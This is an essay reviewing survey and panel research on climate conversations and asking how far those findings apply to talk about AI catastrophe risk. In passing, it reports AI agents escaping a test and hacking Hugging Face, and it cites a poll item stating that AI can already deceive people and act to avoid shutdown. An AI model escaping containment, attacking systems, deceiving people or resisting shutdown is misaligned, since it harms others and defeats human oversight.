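# How far climate conversation research transfers to AI catastrophe risk

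## Climate change and AI catastrophe as subjects of conversation

Climate conversation research studies how often people discuss climate change with family, friends and colleagues, what prompts these conversations, and what they change. It does not cover speeches or news coverage. The field is small. Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, observed that researchers had mostly studied what divides believers from doubters and messages from scientists to the public. Researchers had done little work on conversation, although people count friends and family among their most trusted sources on climate. Latkin, Dayton and colleagues (2024), in *‘They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It’*, still described research on conversations between peers as limited.

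Campaigners had meanwhile settled on talking about climate change as something anyone can do. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe made the best-known case in a TED talk with more than four million views, *The most important thing you can do to fight climate change* (2018). She argued in an interview on Giving Compass that people who never hear the subject mentioned have little reason to care, and that people who do not care have no reason to act. *Breaking the climate silence* (Orr, Borth and colleagues, 2025) ranks talking among the "easiest and most important actions" an individual can take. The usual explanation of why talking should work is based on social norms. The University of Bath (2025) advises that speakers need not convert their friends, who probably care already, but only let them know that caring is normal. Climate Outreach's *Talking climate handbook* (2019) adds that politicians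 need this kind of social consent before they can carry out climate policy.

Climate conversations can be difficult even for people with practice. When Fine (2022), in *Closing the concern-action gap through relational climate conversations*, asked American climate activists what kept them from having more of these conversations, 36% of the responses named the possibility of conflict.

Most Americans rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, even though many of them are worried about it. This finding is known as climate silence. Fine summarises the common psychological explanation, which is that people hear nobody talk about the subject, conclude that nobody else is concerned, and keep quiet themselves. In the British Sociological Association's *(Why) do people self-silence?*, sociologists argue that such explanations are incomplete.

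The field's basic instrument is a survey question about discussion frequency, meaning how often a person says they discuss a topic. Goldberg and colleagues asked Americans, "How often do you discuss global warming with your family and friends?", with answers from never to often. They surveyed the same people twice, about seven months apart (a two-wave panel), so they could use earlier answers to predict later ones. They also measured perceived consensus, the share of experts a person believes agree on a claim.

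In June 2021, Latkin and colleagues asked 805 American adults whether they had talked to a friend or relative about climate change in the past month, and what they had discussed. The most common topic was weather, including drought, hurricanes and smoke from distant wildfires. Few had discussed taking action, and those who had mostly talked about recycling or saving energy. One respondent mentioned writing to elected officials. Nearly a third of those who had not talked about climate change said the subject had not come up. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and do not represent the country.

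### What counts as AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe risk is the risk that AI systems, acting on their own or used by people, cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Some survey wordings are narrower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) borrowed a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which leaves out an engineered plague that kills a billion people and spares the rest. The columnist Soumaya Keynes gives a reason for a broader definition in *كيف تفكر في نهاية العالم؟* ("How do you think about the end of the world?"). People who care only about total extinction can take comfort from how hard it would be to kill everyone, but she thinks it is natural to see little difference between the death of everyone and the death of billions.

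The definition excludes most of what people mean when they say they talk about AI, such as which chatbot writes better cover letters, whether a son used one for his homework, or whether someone will lose their job to AI. It also excludes a government using AI to increase its control over its citizens, as long as humans stay in charge and there are no mass deaths.

People worry more about AI's other harms, such as lost jobs, than about catastrophe. Researchers at the University of Zurich had some people read headlines about AI catastrophe and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised fear of catastrophe, but respondents still worried much more about present problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% named job loss and 27% named rogue AI, which came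 last. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children mobilised them most and existential risk least. A researcher who learns that someone often discusses AI therefore still knows very little about whether that person discusses catastrophe.

### Studies of talk about AI catastrophe

A search of preprints, news and the wider web up to October 2026 found no study of how people's beliefs, worry or behaviour change when they discuss AI catastrophe with friends or family. The search was not exhaustive, and unpublished work may exist.

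The closest evidence is Kestin and Soares's survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him and raised counter-arguments for about 35, and the audience had the last 13. In anonymous polls before and after, attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

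Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard "a little" about the arguments before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

This is weak evidence about conversations between family and friends. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The second poll came right after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted even a week. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, which could have affected their ratings. And hearing a stranger present a finished argument on stage is very different from talking with a relative who has only part of one.

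Other tests used material that people read or watched, without any conversation. *Paper Summary*, a digest of research on American and Dutch adults, describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Depending on the media item, between 26% and 64% of participants rated AI-caused extinction as more likely afterwards. *Effective AI Outreach* describes short explainers that raised concern in a sample of 100. Specialists may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts that included reading material on AI safety, but the small shift towards concern was too weak to establish an effect.

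People do talk about AI catastrophe. Wilson, who writes about AI outreach, found it hard to persuade friends and family of the danger. In the autumn of 2026 the Chicago columnist Steinberg, in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, mentioned one neighbour who had confided her worry to him and another who was storing freeze-dried food. Sources of advice on holding such conversations include the campaign group ControlAI, in *Talking to friends and the public*, and the consumer-technology broadcaster Komando (2026), in *How do we control AI?*, whose subtitle offers something to say when the question comes up at dinner. The people giving this advice have no direct evidence of the conversations' effects.

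### What transfer requires

Anyone who wants such evidence now has to rely on climate research, and needs a rule for deciding which findings transfer. A finding transfers when it holds for another topic because the same cause works through the same steps under similar conditions. For Goldberg and colleagues' main result, the cause to check is discussion with family and friends, the intermediate step is a rise in perceived consensus, and the outcome is stronger belief and more worry. One condition is that climate scientists do overwhelmingly agree, so people who talk about climate change can pass on accurate information that heavily favors one side.

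An invented example shows how these parts can be separated. Ruth remarks at dinner that the heat this week is what climate change feels like. Her brother Sam has slept badly for five nights, so he can compare the remark with his own week, and the next hot spell may remind him of it. He also learns that Ruth is worried. If he asks what the scientists think, she can correctly tell him that nearly all of them agree.

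Suppose Ruth says instead that an AI agent got out of its test and broke into a company's computers, and that one day nobody may be able to stop such a thing. Something similar happened in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* treats the episode as a glimpse of what worries the industry. But Sam has not felt any effects himself. As Keynes points out, the agents did not break into the reader's own email, and the reader may shrug. Sam does learn, as before, that Ruth is worried, but she will have trouble answering if he asks what the experts think. According to the forum answer in *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, there is no such consensus on AI, and it is unclear who the experts would be, since AI researchers work on local progress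 and do not forecast where the whole field will end up. If Ruth tells Sam this, he might end up calmer than he was before he asked.

When a relative brings up either climate change or AI catastrophe, the listener learns that someone close to him is worried. Climate findings that depend on social norms therefore have a fair chance of applying to AI, and a much better one than findings that depend on perceived consensus. George Mason University (2023) cites experiments in which people who saw that others supported climate action became more willing to discuss it, and nothing about that effect is specific to climate.

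The conditions also include two of Ruth's beliefs. Self-efficacy is the belief that she can do something, in this case explain the matter without embarrassing herself. Response efficacy is the belief that doing it would help. *Fostering public climate change discussions from a social interaction perspective* (Tian, Zheng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of 1,169 people. Among those who took climate change seriously, both beliefs were associated with more discussion of it. An escaping software agent is probably harder to explain than a hot week, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

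If a finding fails this test, the climate study is no evidence that talk about AI catastrophe has the same effect, though such talk may still have it for some other reason.

### Four differences

Four differences between the topics bear on whether the steps and conditions match. Each is a claim that evidence could overturn.

Climate change supplies many experienced cues, which are things a person sees or feels directly that bring a risk to mind, while AI catastrophe supplies few. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a column in The American Conservative, recalls that two days of early spring in February set everyone in Ohio talking about global warming. Warnings about AI reach people through what others say or write. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) begins with a mother who came across them in social media posts while walking home from the school run, and Komando's dinner advice followed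 a remark by Bill Gates on *Meet the Press* that AI could cause a billion deaths. This difference would no longer hold if AI incidents began to affect people directly, for example by emptying their bank accounts or leaving a hospital unable to open its records. AI already produces some sensations, and Keynes suggests that irritation at the hum of a new data centre next door may affect how likely people think doom is.

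Concern about AI catastrophe is also younger. Climate has been part of the American national conversation for more than four decades (Kluger, 2025, *How To Encourage More People to Talk About Climate Change*). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A newer concern ought to have less attitude strength, which is how well an opinion lasts, resists argument and guides behaviour. If so, one conversation could change more minds about AI than about climate, but the change could fade sooner. The newcomers at Harvard fit the first part of that prediction, but nobody followed them long enough to check whether the change faded sooner.

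Chatbots make AI an everyday subject. Steinberg and the columnist at The American Conservative were both unsure what to make of the warnings, and each asked an AI system how AI might kill everyone and wrote up the reply. Climate change offers no equivalent. Daily use may make it easier for people to start talking about catastrophe, or it may keep their conversations about AI on everyday uses such as recipes and homework.

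The party gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer, is smaller on AI than on climate. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. That could change quickly. Big Technology describes politicians seizing on the latest warnings to call for hearings and pauses, and once party leaders take sides, their supporters have a party cue, a signal about what to think of the issue.

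### Arguments over the climate analogy

Whether climate is a good model for AI is also a public argument, with people who care about AI risk on both sides of it. *Notes from the other existential risk* is the fullest case in favour. Its author, who has spent most of a working life on climate campaigns, draws five lessons from the movement's mistakes:

- It turned 1.5°C of warming into a cliff edge, and then had to explain, when 2024 became the first full year above that level, that the cause was not lost. Debates over the arrival date of human-level AI look similar to the author.
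- It treated adaptation to a warmer world as surrender.
- It wrote off China, which went on to make over 80% of the world's solar panels.
- It relied on facts and fear and got denial and helplessness, when personal, everyday arguments were what drew people in.
- It expected a crisis to do the work of a movement. The essay predicts that the Hugging Face attack will pass out of the news as storms and floods did.

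The lesson about facts and fear bears most directly on conversation, but if it means starting with jobs and children, the conversation may never get to catastrophe. The evidence for the lesson is also partly one campaigner's impressions, such as which speech drew the loudest applause at a UN meeting.

The same essay describes three differences between the two issues. Climate change has billions of emitters, whereas AI has a handful of leading laboratories. Restraint is harder to argue for in AI because people claim it would cure cancer, which nobody claimed of fossil fuels. Climate scientists also had time to build a consensus, but AI safety advocates still lack one, and this is the step that failed at Ruth's table.

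In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren finds the resemblance closer because both debates focus on a point of no return, both have prophets of doom, and both lack political will more than technical solutions. A student project on offer at the University of Waterloo would apply lessons from climate communication to existential risks from AI, though its description acknowledges that AI moves faster and has no institution like the UN's climate panel, the IPCC.

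Others who want AI catastrophe taken seriously reject the comparison. One objection is that climate change is catastrophic but not existential, so the analogy makes it harder for listeners to grasp what an existential risk is. Another is that climate change is seen as a left-wing cause. Conservatives who hear that AI is like climate change may oppose action on AI for that reason alone, and progressives may answer that AI is a distraction from the real issue. Listeners may also be tired of climate warnings after decades of them. The American Conservative's columnist, for example, cites climate deadlines that kept moving as a reason to doubt the warnings about AI, though that doubt is weakening. The objector to the climate comparison prefers one with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, promise benefits, and cannot guarantee that nothing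 gets out.

Most of these objections are about what to say to a listener. ControlAI's guide suggests telling a friend that climate change became an existential threat because people built powerful technologies they did not understand. Even if that is poor advice, climate findings may still transfer, because the same steps can work on a listener who never hears the word "climate". The objection about partisanship does affect transfer, because researchers collected their American data while Americans were divided by party over climate. That division is therefore one of the conditions AI would have to share for the findings to transfer.

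## How often people talk about each risk, and whether chatbot use counts

Most of the evidence for climate silence comes from a single American survey, which research centres at Yale and George Mason University have run since 2008. In 2020, 36% of Americans said they discussed global warming with family and friends often or occasionally, according to *The Relationship between Social Norms, Avoidance, Future Orientation, and Willingness to Engage*. George Mason University reported 37% for December 2022. The share was 31% in the latest edition, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), for which researchers interviewed 1,068 adults in April 2026. Of these adults, 4% said they discussed global warming often, 27% occasionally, 34% rarely and 35% never. The combined share who answered rarely or never was the largest since spring 2016.

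Samples of this size have a margin of error of about three points, so a fall of six points is probably more than chance. Worry about global warming did not fall with it, and in April 2026, 66% of Americans were at least somewhat worried, well within the range of recent years. But since the highs of 2021 and 2022, the share who come across global warming in the media at least once a month has dropped from 57% to 39%, and the share who hear people they know talk about it that often has dropped from 25% to 17%. Less news may mean fewer occasions to talk, although the two declines together don't prove it. Boredom seems a weaker explanation, since 74% of Americans are still at least a little interested in news about how global warming affects their own community, though that is a low bar for interest.

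The share of people who say they never discuss global warming also depends on the answers a survey offers. The previous edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) surveyed 1,146 adults in November 2025, with answers ranging from "every day" to "never". One in five discussed global warming at least a few times a month, 36% a few times a year, and 44% never. When the same researchers used the older set of answers five months later, 35% said "never". Someone who had one climate conversation all year could answer "rarely" on the older list, but would have to choose between "a few times a year" and "never" on the other. The nine-point difference is probably due more to the wording than to an increase in conversation.

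Latkin and colleagues asked only about the past month, and 37% of their respondents recalled a climate conversation. That is nearly twice the share who told the Yale and George Mason researchers that they talk about climate a few times a month, but Latkin's survey counted people who had talked just once, and most of its respondents had university degrees. A survey about AI would have to copy one of these questions exactly for its result to be comparable with the climate figures.

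### How often people discuss other public issues

The word "silence" suggests that people avoid climate change in particular, which can only be checked against how often they discuss other subjects. Keskintürk, Kiley and Vaisey (2025) provide those figures in *What Are You Talking About?* They took 88 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, on subjects including abortion, belief in God and spending on space exploration. In June 2024 they showed each of 2,117 adults 15 randomly chosen questions and asked how often each issue had come up in conversation over the past year. They converted the answers into days, counting "never" as 0, "about once or twice" as 1.5, "several times" as 6, "about once a month" as 12, "2-3 times a month" as 30, and "once a week or more" as 52.

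People discussed the average issue on about 6.8 days a year. The most common answer was "never", and about 60% of all answers were either "never" or "about once or twice". Even confidence in Congress, one of the most discussed political subjects, came up on only 10.9 days a year. Spending on the environment came up on 8.6 days, compared with 5.1 for spending on mass transportation and 4.3 for space exploration.

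Americans don't appear to avoid discussing climate change more than other public issues. On average, fewer than 20% of people discussed any given one of the 88 issues about once a month or more, and in November 2025, 20% of Americans discussed global warming at least a few times a month. This comparison is rough because "global warming" is broader than most of the 88 issues and the samples differ.

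A few people also do much of the talking. Participants who often discussed one issue tended to discuss the others often too, with an average correlation of 0.49 between pairs of issues. Keskintürk and colleagues estimated each person's average across all 88 issues and found that most people clustered around one or two discussions per issue a year. A small group who follow politics almost as a hobby raised the overall average to 6.8 days.

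These results don't fit well with the usual explanation of climate silence, that people keep quiet because they think nobody else cares. Keskintürk and colleagues found that people did talk less about sensitive issues, but also rated them as less important. In general, people discussed the issues they thought important. The researchers saw little evidence that people struggle to talk about what matters to them.

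Climate could be an exception. In November 2025, 61% of Americans underestimated how many other Americans were worried about global warming, and only 8% got the figure about right. The correlations also compare issues with one another, so they could easily miss individuals who want to talk about climate change but don't dare. But many people may just lack an occasion to talk about it. In *The Relationship between Social Norms*, 81% of respondents were at least somewhat willing to talk to family and friends about climate change, while only 23% did so several times a month or more. People can easily overstate their willingness in a survey, so the real gap is probably smaller.

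Keskintürk and colleagues recruited from an opt-in online panel, and they expect people to overstate how often they discuss public issues. Their questions also leave out subjects that get brief bursts of news coverage. AI catastrophe may be one of these, discussed often in the week after an incident and very little a month later. Their results still provide a baseline. If a survey found that most Americans rarely discuss AI catastrophe, it would be like most public issues in that respect, and the finding would not show that fear or embarrassment was keeping people quiet.

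### What predicts climate talk

Orr and colleagues studied what distinguishes people who talk about global warming from people who do not. They used three rounds of the Yale and George Mason survey from 2020 and 2021, with more than 3,000 respondents in all. People discussed global warming more if they worried about it, thought it dangerous, came across it in the media, or perceived social norms in favour of action. The survey measures both descriptive norms (believing that one's family and friends are trying to reduce global warming) and injunctive norms (believing that they think one should try to reduce it oneself).

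Sources conflict on whether perceived scientific consensus also predicts conversation. The paper's abstract lists it among the significant predictors. But Kluger, who interviewed Orr for *TIME*, reports that three beliefs sparked little or no conversation: that scientists agree global warming is happening, that it is happening, and that humans are causing it. Orr suggested to him that these beliefs may lead people to talk indirectly, by making them worried. That could reconcile the two accounts if perceived consensus predicts talk on its own but adds little once the analysis controls for worry.

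The raw differences between groups are large. George Mason University's figures for December 2022 compare people on several of the same characteristics:

| Characteristic | Discuss global warming at least occasionally | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hear people they know talk about it at least monthly | 76% | 22% of those who hear it less often |
| Think family and friends make an effort | 66% | 20% of those who perceive a weaker norm |
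| Think family and friends expect them to act | 61% | 20% of those who perceive a weaker norm |
| Hear about it in the media at least monthly | 45% | 27% of those who hear it less often |

The difference in the first row is inflated because the two survey questions partly measure the same event. People usually hear a friend talk about global warming in a conversation they are taking part in themselves. The media figures don't have this problem, and the difference there is much smaller.

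People who worry more about global warming also tend to talk about it more. The researchers sort Americans into six groups, from the Alarmed, who worry most, to the Dismissive, who are the most likely to think global warming is not happening. Among the Alarmed, 83% discussed the subject at least occasionally, compared with 14% of the Cautious, 3% of the Doubtful and 10% of the Dismissive. The difference between the last two groups may be due to chance because the groups are small, but discussion frequency does include conversations in which someone calls global warming a hoax. A survey of AI talk would likewise count people who bring up extinction to laugh at it.

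All of these results are cross-sectional. Each respondent answered at one point in time, so the data cannot show which factors led to discussion, although Kluger presents Orr's analysis as doing so. Worry may prompt conversation or result from it, or some other trait may produce both. Interest in politics is an obvious candidate. Keskintürk and colleagues found that people who pay more attention to politics report more conversations about the issues they were shown, and such people presumably see more climate news too. Unless researchers control for that interest, they may conclude that news coverage caused conversations that the same people would have had anyway.

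### Where AI stands on the same predictors

Americans worry about AI, but their worries cover many things besides catastrophe. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February 2026. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% thought it would make their personal information less secure. If worry leads people to talk, they will presumably talk about whatever worries them, which may be data security rather than catastrophe.

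People are more likely to expect global warming and AI to harm others, or society as a whole, than to harm them personally. In April 2026, 68% of Americans expected global warming to do at least moderate harm to future generations, but only 45% expected it to harm them personally. Pew found a similar but smaller difference for AI, with 40% expecting a negative effect on society and 31% on themselves. Neither Pew question mentions catastrophe, but *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closer. It reports a Bryson Gillette poll of 2,000 adults, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Half of the respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. About half also expected AI that matches human experts to arrive with minimal safeguards.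 So perceived risk may well be high enough to start conversations. However, the poll gave respondents a description of advanced AI and the dispute over it, and someone who agrees with a grave statement in a questionnaire may not think of it again for months.

Social norms are harder to carry over. Respondents to the climate survey say whether their family and friends make an effort to reduce global warming, and some of that effort is visible, such as a neighbour's solar panels or a cousin's decision to stop flying. Households can do hardly anything visible about AI catastrophe. The nearest equivalent would be refusing to use chatbots. Half of American adults do not use them, but 60% of these non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason. Only 3% gave fear of other people's judgement as a major reason, so the pressure not to use chatbots seems weak, though the question misses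 people who feel that pressure and use them anyway. In the earlier example, Ruth can tell Sam that she is worried, but he will not see her doing anything about it. Findings about friends' feelings are therefore more likely to transfer than findings about their actions.

Experts have no consensus on AI like the one they have on climate. If Orr is right that perceiving a consensus leads people to worry, and that worry leads them to talk, the lack of one may matter less for how often people talk about AI, because Americans already worry about it. It could still matter a great deal for what those conversations change.

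AI looks strongest on media exposure. In December 2022, 26% of Americans had heard or read a lot about AI. By February 2026 the share was 48%, and nearly everyone else had heard at least a little. Monthly media exposure to global warming, by contrast, has fallen. But much of what people hear about AI concerns new products, schoolwork or share prices, and someone who has seen many articles about ChatGPT may have seen few about losing control of AI. Media exposure is also associated with a smaller difference in how much people talk about climate than norms are, so a rise in coverage alone gives little reason to expect a large rise in conversation.

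### What surveys have measured about AI talk

No pollster appears to have asked a national sample how often they discuss AI catastrophe with family and friends. Pew's report covers how much people have heard about AI, how often they use it and what they expect from it, but includes no question about discussing it. Bryson Gillette asked how often people had thought about AI's long-term effects on society, and about half had done so with some frequency. Among those who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do, 59% thought about the long-term effects more often.

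How often people think about an issue is only a rough guide to how often they discuss it. In November 2025, 38% of Americans thought about global warming at least a few times a month, but only 20% discussed it that often. Keskintürk and colleagues found a narrower gap, with people thinking about the average issue on 1.8 more days a year than they discussed it. If AI resembles climate, perhaps half of the people who regularly think about its long-term effects also discuss them regularly, but this is a guess based on one other subject. "Long-term effects" covers lost jobs and changes to schools as well as catastrophe.

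If a survey asked how often people discuss "AI", most of the conversations it counted would probably be about chatbots and what they can do. When Pew asked respondents to name the first type of AI they thought of, chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, including mentions of *The Terminator*. Another 7% named images or videos, and 1% named work or jobs. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face five months later, though the attack may since have brought them to more people's minds.

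A useful survey would name the risk in the question. It could ask about conversations in the past month and what people said in them, as Latkin and colleagues did for climate. The cheapest design might be to repeat Keskintürk and colleagues' study with AI catastrophe as an 89th issue, which would show whether people discuss it more or less than Congress or the environment.

Such a survey should also record where the conversations took place. Keskintürk and colleagues suggest that religion is among the most discussed subjects partly because congregations bring people together to talk about it. Workplaces might do the same for AI, since 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. Colleagues who share a tool have a reason to discuss it, but much less reason to bring up extinction. Still, a conversation about whether the tool will replace them might eventually lead to that subject.

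### Chatbot use

Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. In the summer of 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, though Pew has since changed the wording of the question. About a quarter of adults now use chatbots daily, including 4% who do so almost constantly. The most common use is searching for information (42% of all adults). A quarter use them for fun, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support.

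These counts of chatbot users don't measure how often people talk about AI with friends or relatives. Someone who asks a chatbot for a chicken recipe has used AI without discussing it, just as someone can drive to work without discussing global warming.

Some people ask chatbots about catastrophe, as the columnist Steinberg did. This could replace the part of a conversation with a friend that conveys information. Sam could ask a chatbot what experts think of Ruth's fears, and might get a better summary of the experts' disagreements than she could give him. But the chatbot could not tell him that Ruth or others in his family are worried, and the findings about norms depend on people learning that those close to them are worried.

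Chatbot use could also indirectly increase or reduce how much people talk about AI with each other. Someone might read out a chatbot's strange answer at dinner and start a family discussion about where the technology is heading, or might ask the chatbot about that and never raise it with the family. Pew measured neither effect, but it did ask users how chatbots affected their relationships with other people. Of those users, 72% said chatbots neither helped nor hurt, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. Users therefore don't report a large effect in either direction, but they could easily fail to notice a conversation that never happened.

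### Whether use raises or lowers concern

Chatbot use might also matter because it could make people more or less worried. A person who watches a chatbot miscount the guests for a wedding may find it hard to believe that its successors could overpower humanity. Another may notice how much the chatbot has improved in a year and start to wonder how far the improvement will go.

The Pew data allow comparisons between groups that use chatbots a lot and groups that use them less, but they contain no direct test.

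| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively | Expect AI to affect society positively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 24% | 30% |
| White adults | 46% | 43% | 15% |

Young adults use chatbots far more than older adults and are more pessimistic about AI. But richer people use them far more than poorer people and are less pessimistic, and the same is true of Asian adults compared with white adults. If chatbot use strongly affected pessimism in one direction, these comparisons would probably agree more than they do. The published figures are also only group averages, so they cannot show whether the pessimism among people under 30 comes mainly from the third of them who do not use chatbots.

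Trends over time also don't suggest that chatbot use has made people more trusting. Chatbot use grew quickly between August 2024 and February 2026, but the share of Americans with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly stayed at about six in ten. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate it rose from 62% to 67%. However, other events in those 18 months may have offset any reassurance from daily use, and distrusting companies is not the same as fearing catastrophe.

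People can evidently come to support unrestricted development of advanced AI without using AI daily. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 39% of daily users supported it, which made them one of the most supportive groups. This figure seems the most favourable to the idea that using AI reassures people. But 39% of those who scored lowest on the quiz about AI's abilities also supported it, and 29% of those low scorers had never used AI tools.

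People who supported unrestricted development could also support other approaches. Among daily users, the three most popular approaches were to regulate AI like software, to regulate it like pharmaceuticals, and to develop it slowly under heavy regulation. Daily users differed more clearly from people with little experience over an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. A pause was among the top three approaches for people who had never used AI tools or had used them once or twice, but not for people who used them monthly, weekly or daily.

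Concern about AI seems to rise with knowledge of it but not with use. The quiz asked which of the listed things AI can already do, and 24% of respondents scored high. Of these, 77% thought the danger of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. High scorers used AI about as much as everyone else, so greater use cannot explain the difference. The quiz's content may explain some of it, because to get full marks, respondents had to know that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already feared AI would be more likely to have read about that or to guess it.

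### Who becomes a heavy user

The larger difficulty is that people choose whether to use chatbots, and their opinions of AI influence the choice. Among non-users in Pew's survey, 54% said concern about their personal information was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, and 45% said they did not trust chatbots to be accurate. Four in ten said they were not at all likely to use one in the next year. If distrustful people avoid chatbots, users will seem less worried about AI than non-users even if using chatbots hasn't changed anyone's opinion.

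Heavy users also differ from other people in gender and occupation. More men than women use chatbots daily (27% against 20%), and fewer men expect AI to harm society (36% against 43%). Bryson Gillette found that 17% of Americans wanted companies to develop expert-level AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Of this group, 64% were male, 20% worked in technology, and four in ten used AI tools daily. Among people whose work is AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. These people both use AI constantly and earn their living from it, and a single survey cannot separate the two influences.

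An experiment could test whether using chatbots changes how concerned people are about AI catastrophe. Researchers could recruit people who do not use chatbots, give a randomly chosen half free access and some help getting started, and ask everyone about their concern before and several months afterwards. The second questionnaire should also ask whether the subject had come up with family and friends. The design would exclude the 40% of non-users who refuse to use a chatbot, so it would show the effect only on people open to trying one. Until someone runs such a study, the safest reading of the existing data is that the effect of use on concern is unknown and probably not large in either direction.

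### Weariness with AI as a subject

People might also avoid the subject because they are tired of hearing about AI. Concern would then be a poor guide to how often people talk about it, since worried people can be tired of the subject too. Good polling on this is hard to find. The lack of interest that non-users report to Pew concerns AI tools, as does the finding that 25% of users enjoy chatbots not too much or not at all. Someone with no interest in using ChatGPT may still care a lot about whether AI companies can control what they are building.

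To measure how tired people are of AI, pollsters would need to ask separately about advertising and unrequested AI features, job market predictions, and warnings of catastrophe. Someone annoyed by an assistant that keeps offering to rewrite her emails may still want to hear about an agent that escaped from its test, and may even welcome the story because it gives her a stronger reason to complain.

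## A panel study of climate talk and belief in scientific agreement

Goldberg and colleagues used a two-wave panel to test whether climate talk changes people's beliefs or follows from them. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,263 American adults between 27 February and 10 March 2015, and 905 of them answered a second survey about seven months later. To make up for the 28% who dropped out, they used a statistical method that works well only if the dropouts would have answered much like people who resembled them in the first survey.

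Both surveys used the same questions. Respondents rated how often they discussed global warming from 1 (never) to 4 (often). For perceived consensus, they estimated what percentage of climate scientists think human-caused global warming is happening. They also reported whether they thought global warming was happening, what they thought caused it, and how much they worried about it.

### How the model works

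Goldberg and colleagues used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each answer in the second survey from the answers in the first. For example, two people might both have guessed in March that 60% of climate scientists agreed, though one often talked about global warming and the other rarely did. If frequent talkers tend to give higher estimates in October than quiet people who started from the same guess, the difference appears in the model as an effect of talk. The model also tests the reverse effect, by comparing how often people talked in October if they had talked equally often in March but given different estimates of agreement.

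Both comparisons gave positive results. The coefficients below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. The first means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on climate talk in March scored 0.080 standard deviations higher on perceived consensus in October, after allowing for their earlier estimates.

| Relationship | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
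|---|---|---|
| Earlier talk and later perceived consensus | 0.080 | 0.029 to 0.131 |
| Earlier perceived consensus and later talk | 0.100 | 0.042 to 0.156 |
| Talk and belief that warming is happening, through perceived consensus | 0.015 | 0.013 to 0.016 |
| Talk and belief that humans cause warming, through perceived consensus | 0.025 | 0.021 to 0.030 |
| Talk and worry, through perceived consensus | 0.018 | 0.013 to 0.023 |

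The figures for belief and worry are indirect effects. People whose estimates of scientific agreement rose also tended to become surer that warming is happening and human-caused, and more worried about it. Researchers normally calculate an indirect effect by multiplying the coefficients along the path. If the coefficient from talk to perceived agreement is 0.080, and the coefficient from perceived agreement to belief in human causes is about 0.31, then the indirect effect of talk on that belief is 0.025.

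People who began talking about climate change more also worried about it more, even apart from any change in how much scientific agreement they perceived. They did not become more certain that warming was happening or that humans were causing it. This matters for AI because that part of the link between talk and worry does not depend on experts agreeing.

Goldberg told the Los Angeles Times, in the interview *Want to do something about global warming?*, that one step up in discussion frequency, such as from rarely to occasionally, predicted a rise of 2 to 3 percentage points in estimated scientific agreement. He called this modest but thought it mattered, since the most common estimate was around 50% and the true figure is about 97%. At that rate, a person who went from never discussing climate to discussing it often would close 6 to 9 points of the 47-point gap.

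### Whether talk causes the change

The researchers defend their causal claim by noting that the model controls for people's answers in the first survey. Someone who had always talked a lot and always believed in the consensus should not affect the result, because the model measures change since March. This is an advantage over a single survey, but a weaker one than it seems, because one answer is an imprecise measure of what a person usually thinks, especially when the question asks for a percentage that few people have considered. A woman with a strong interest in climate might guess 50% one day and 80% on another. If she guessed low in March, her frequent talk predicts a higher guess next time, even if talking never taught her anything.

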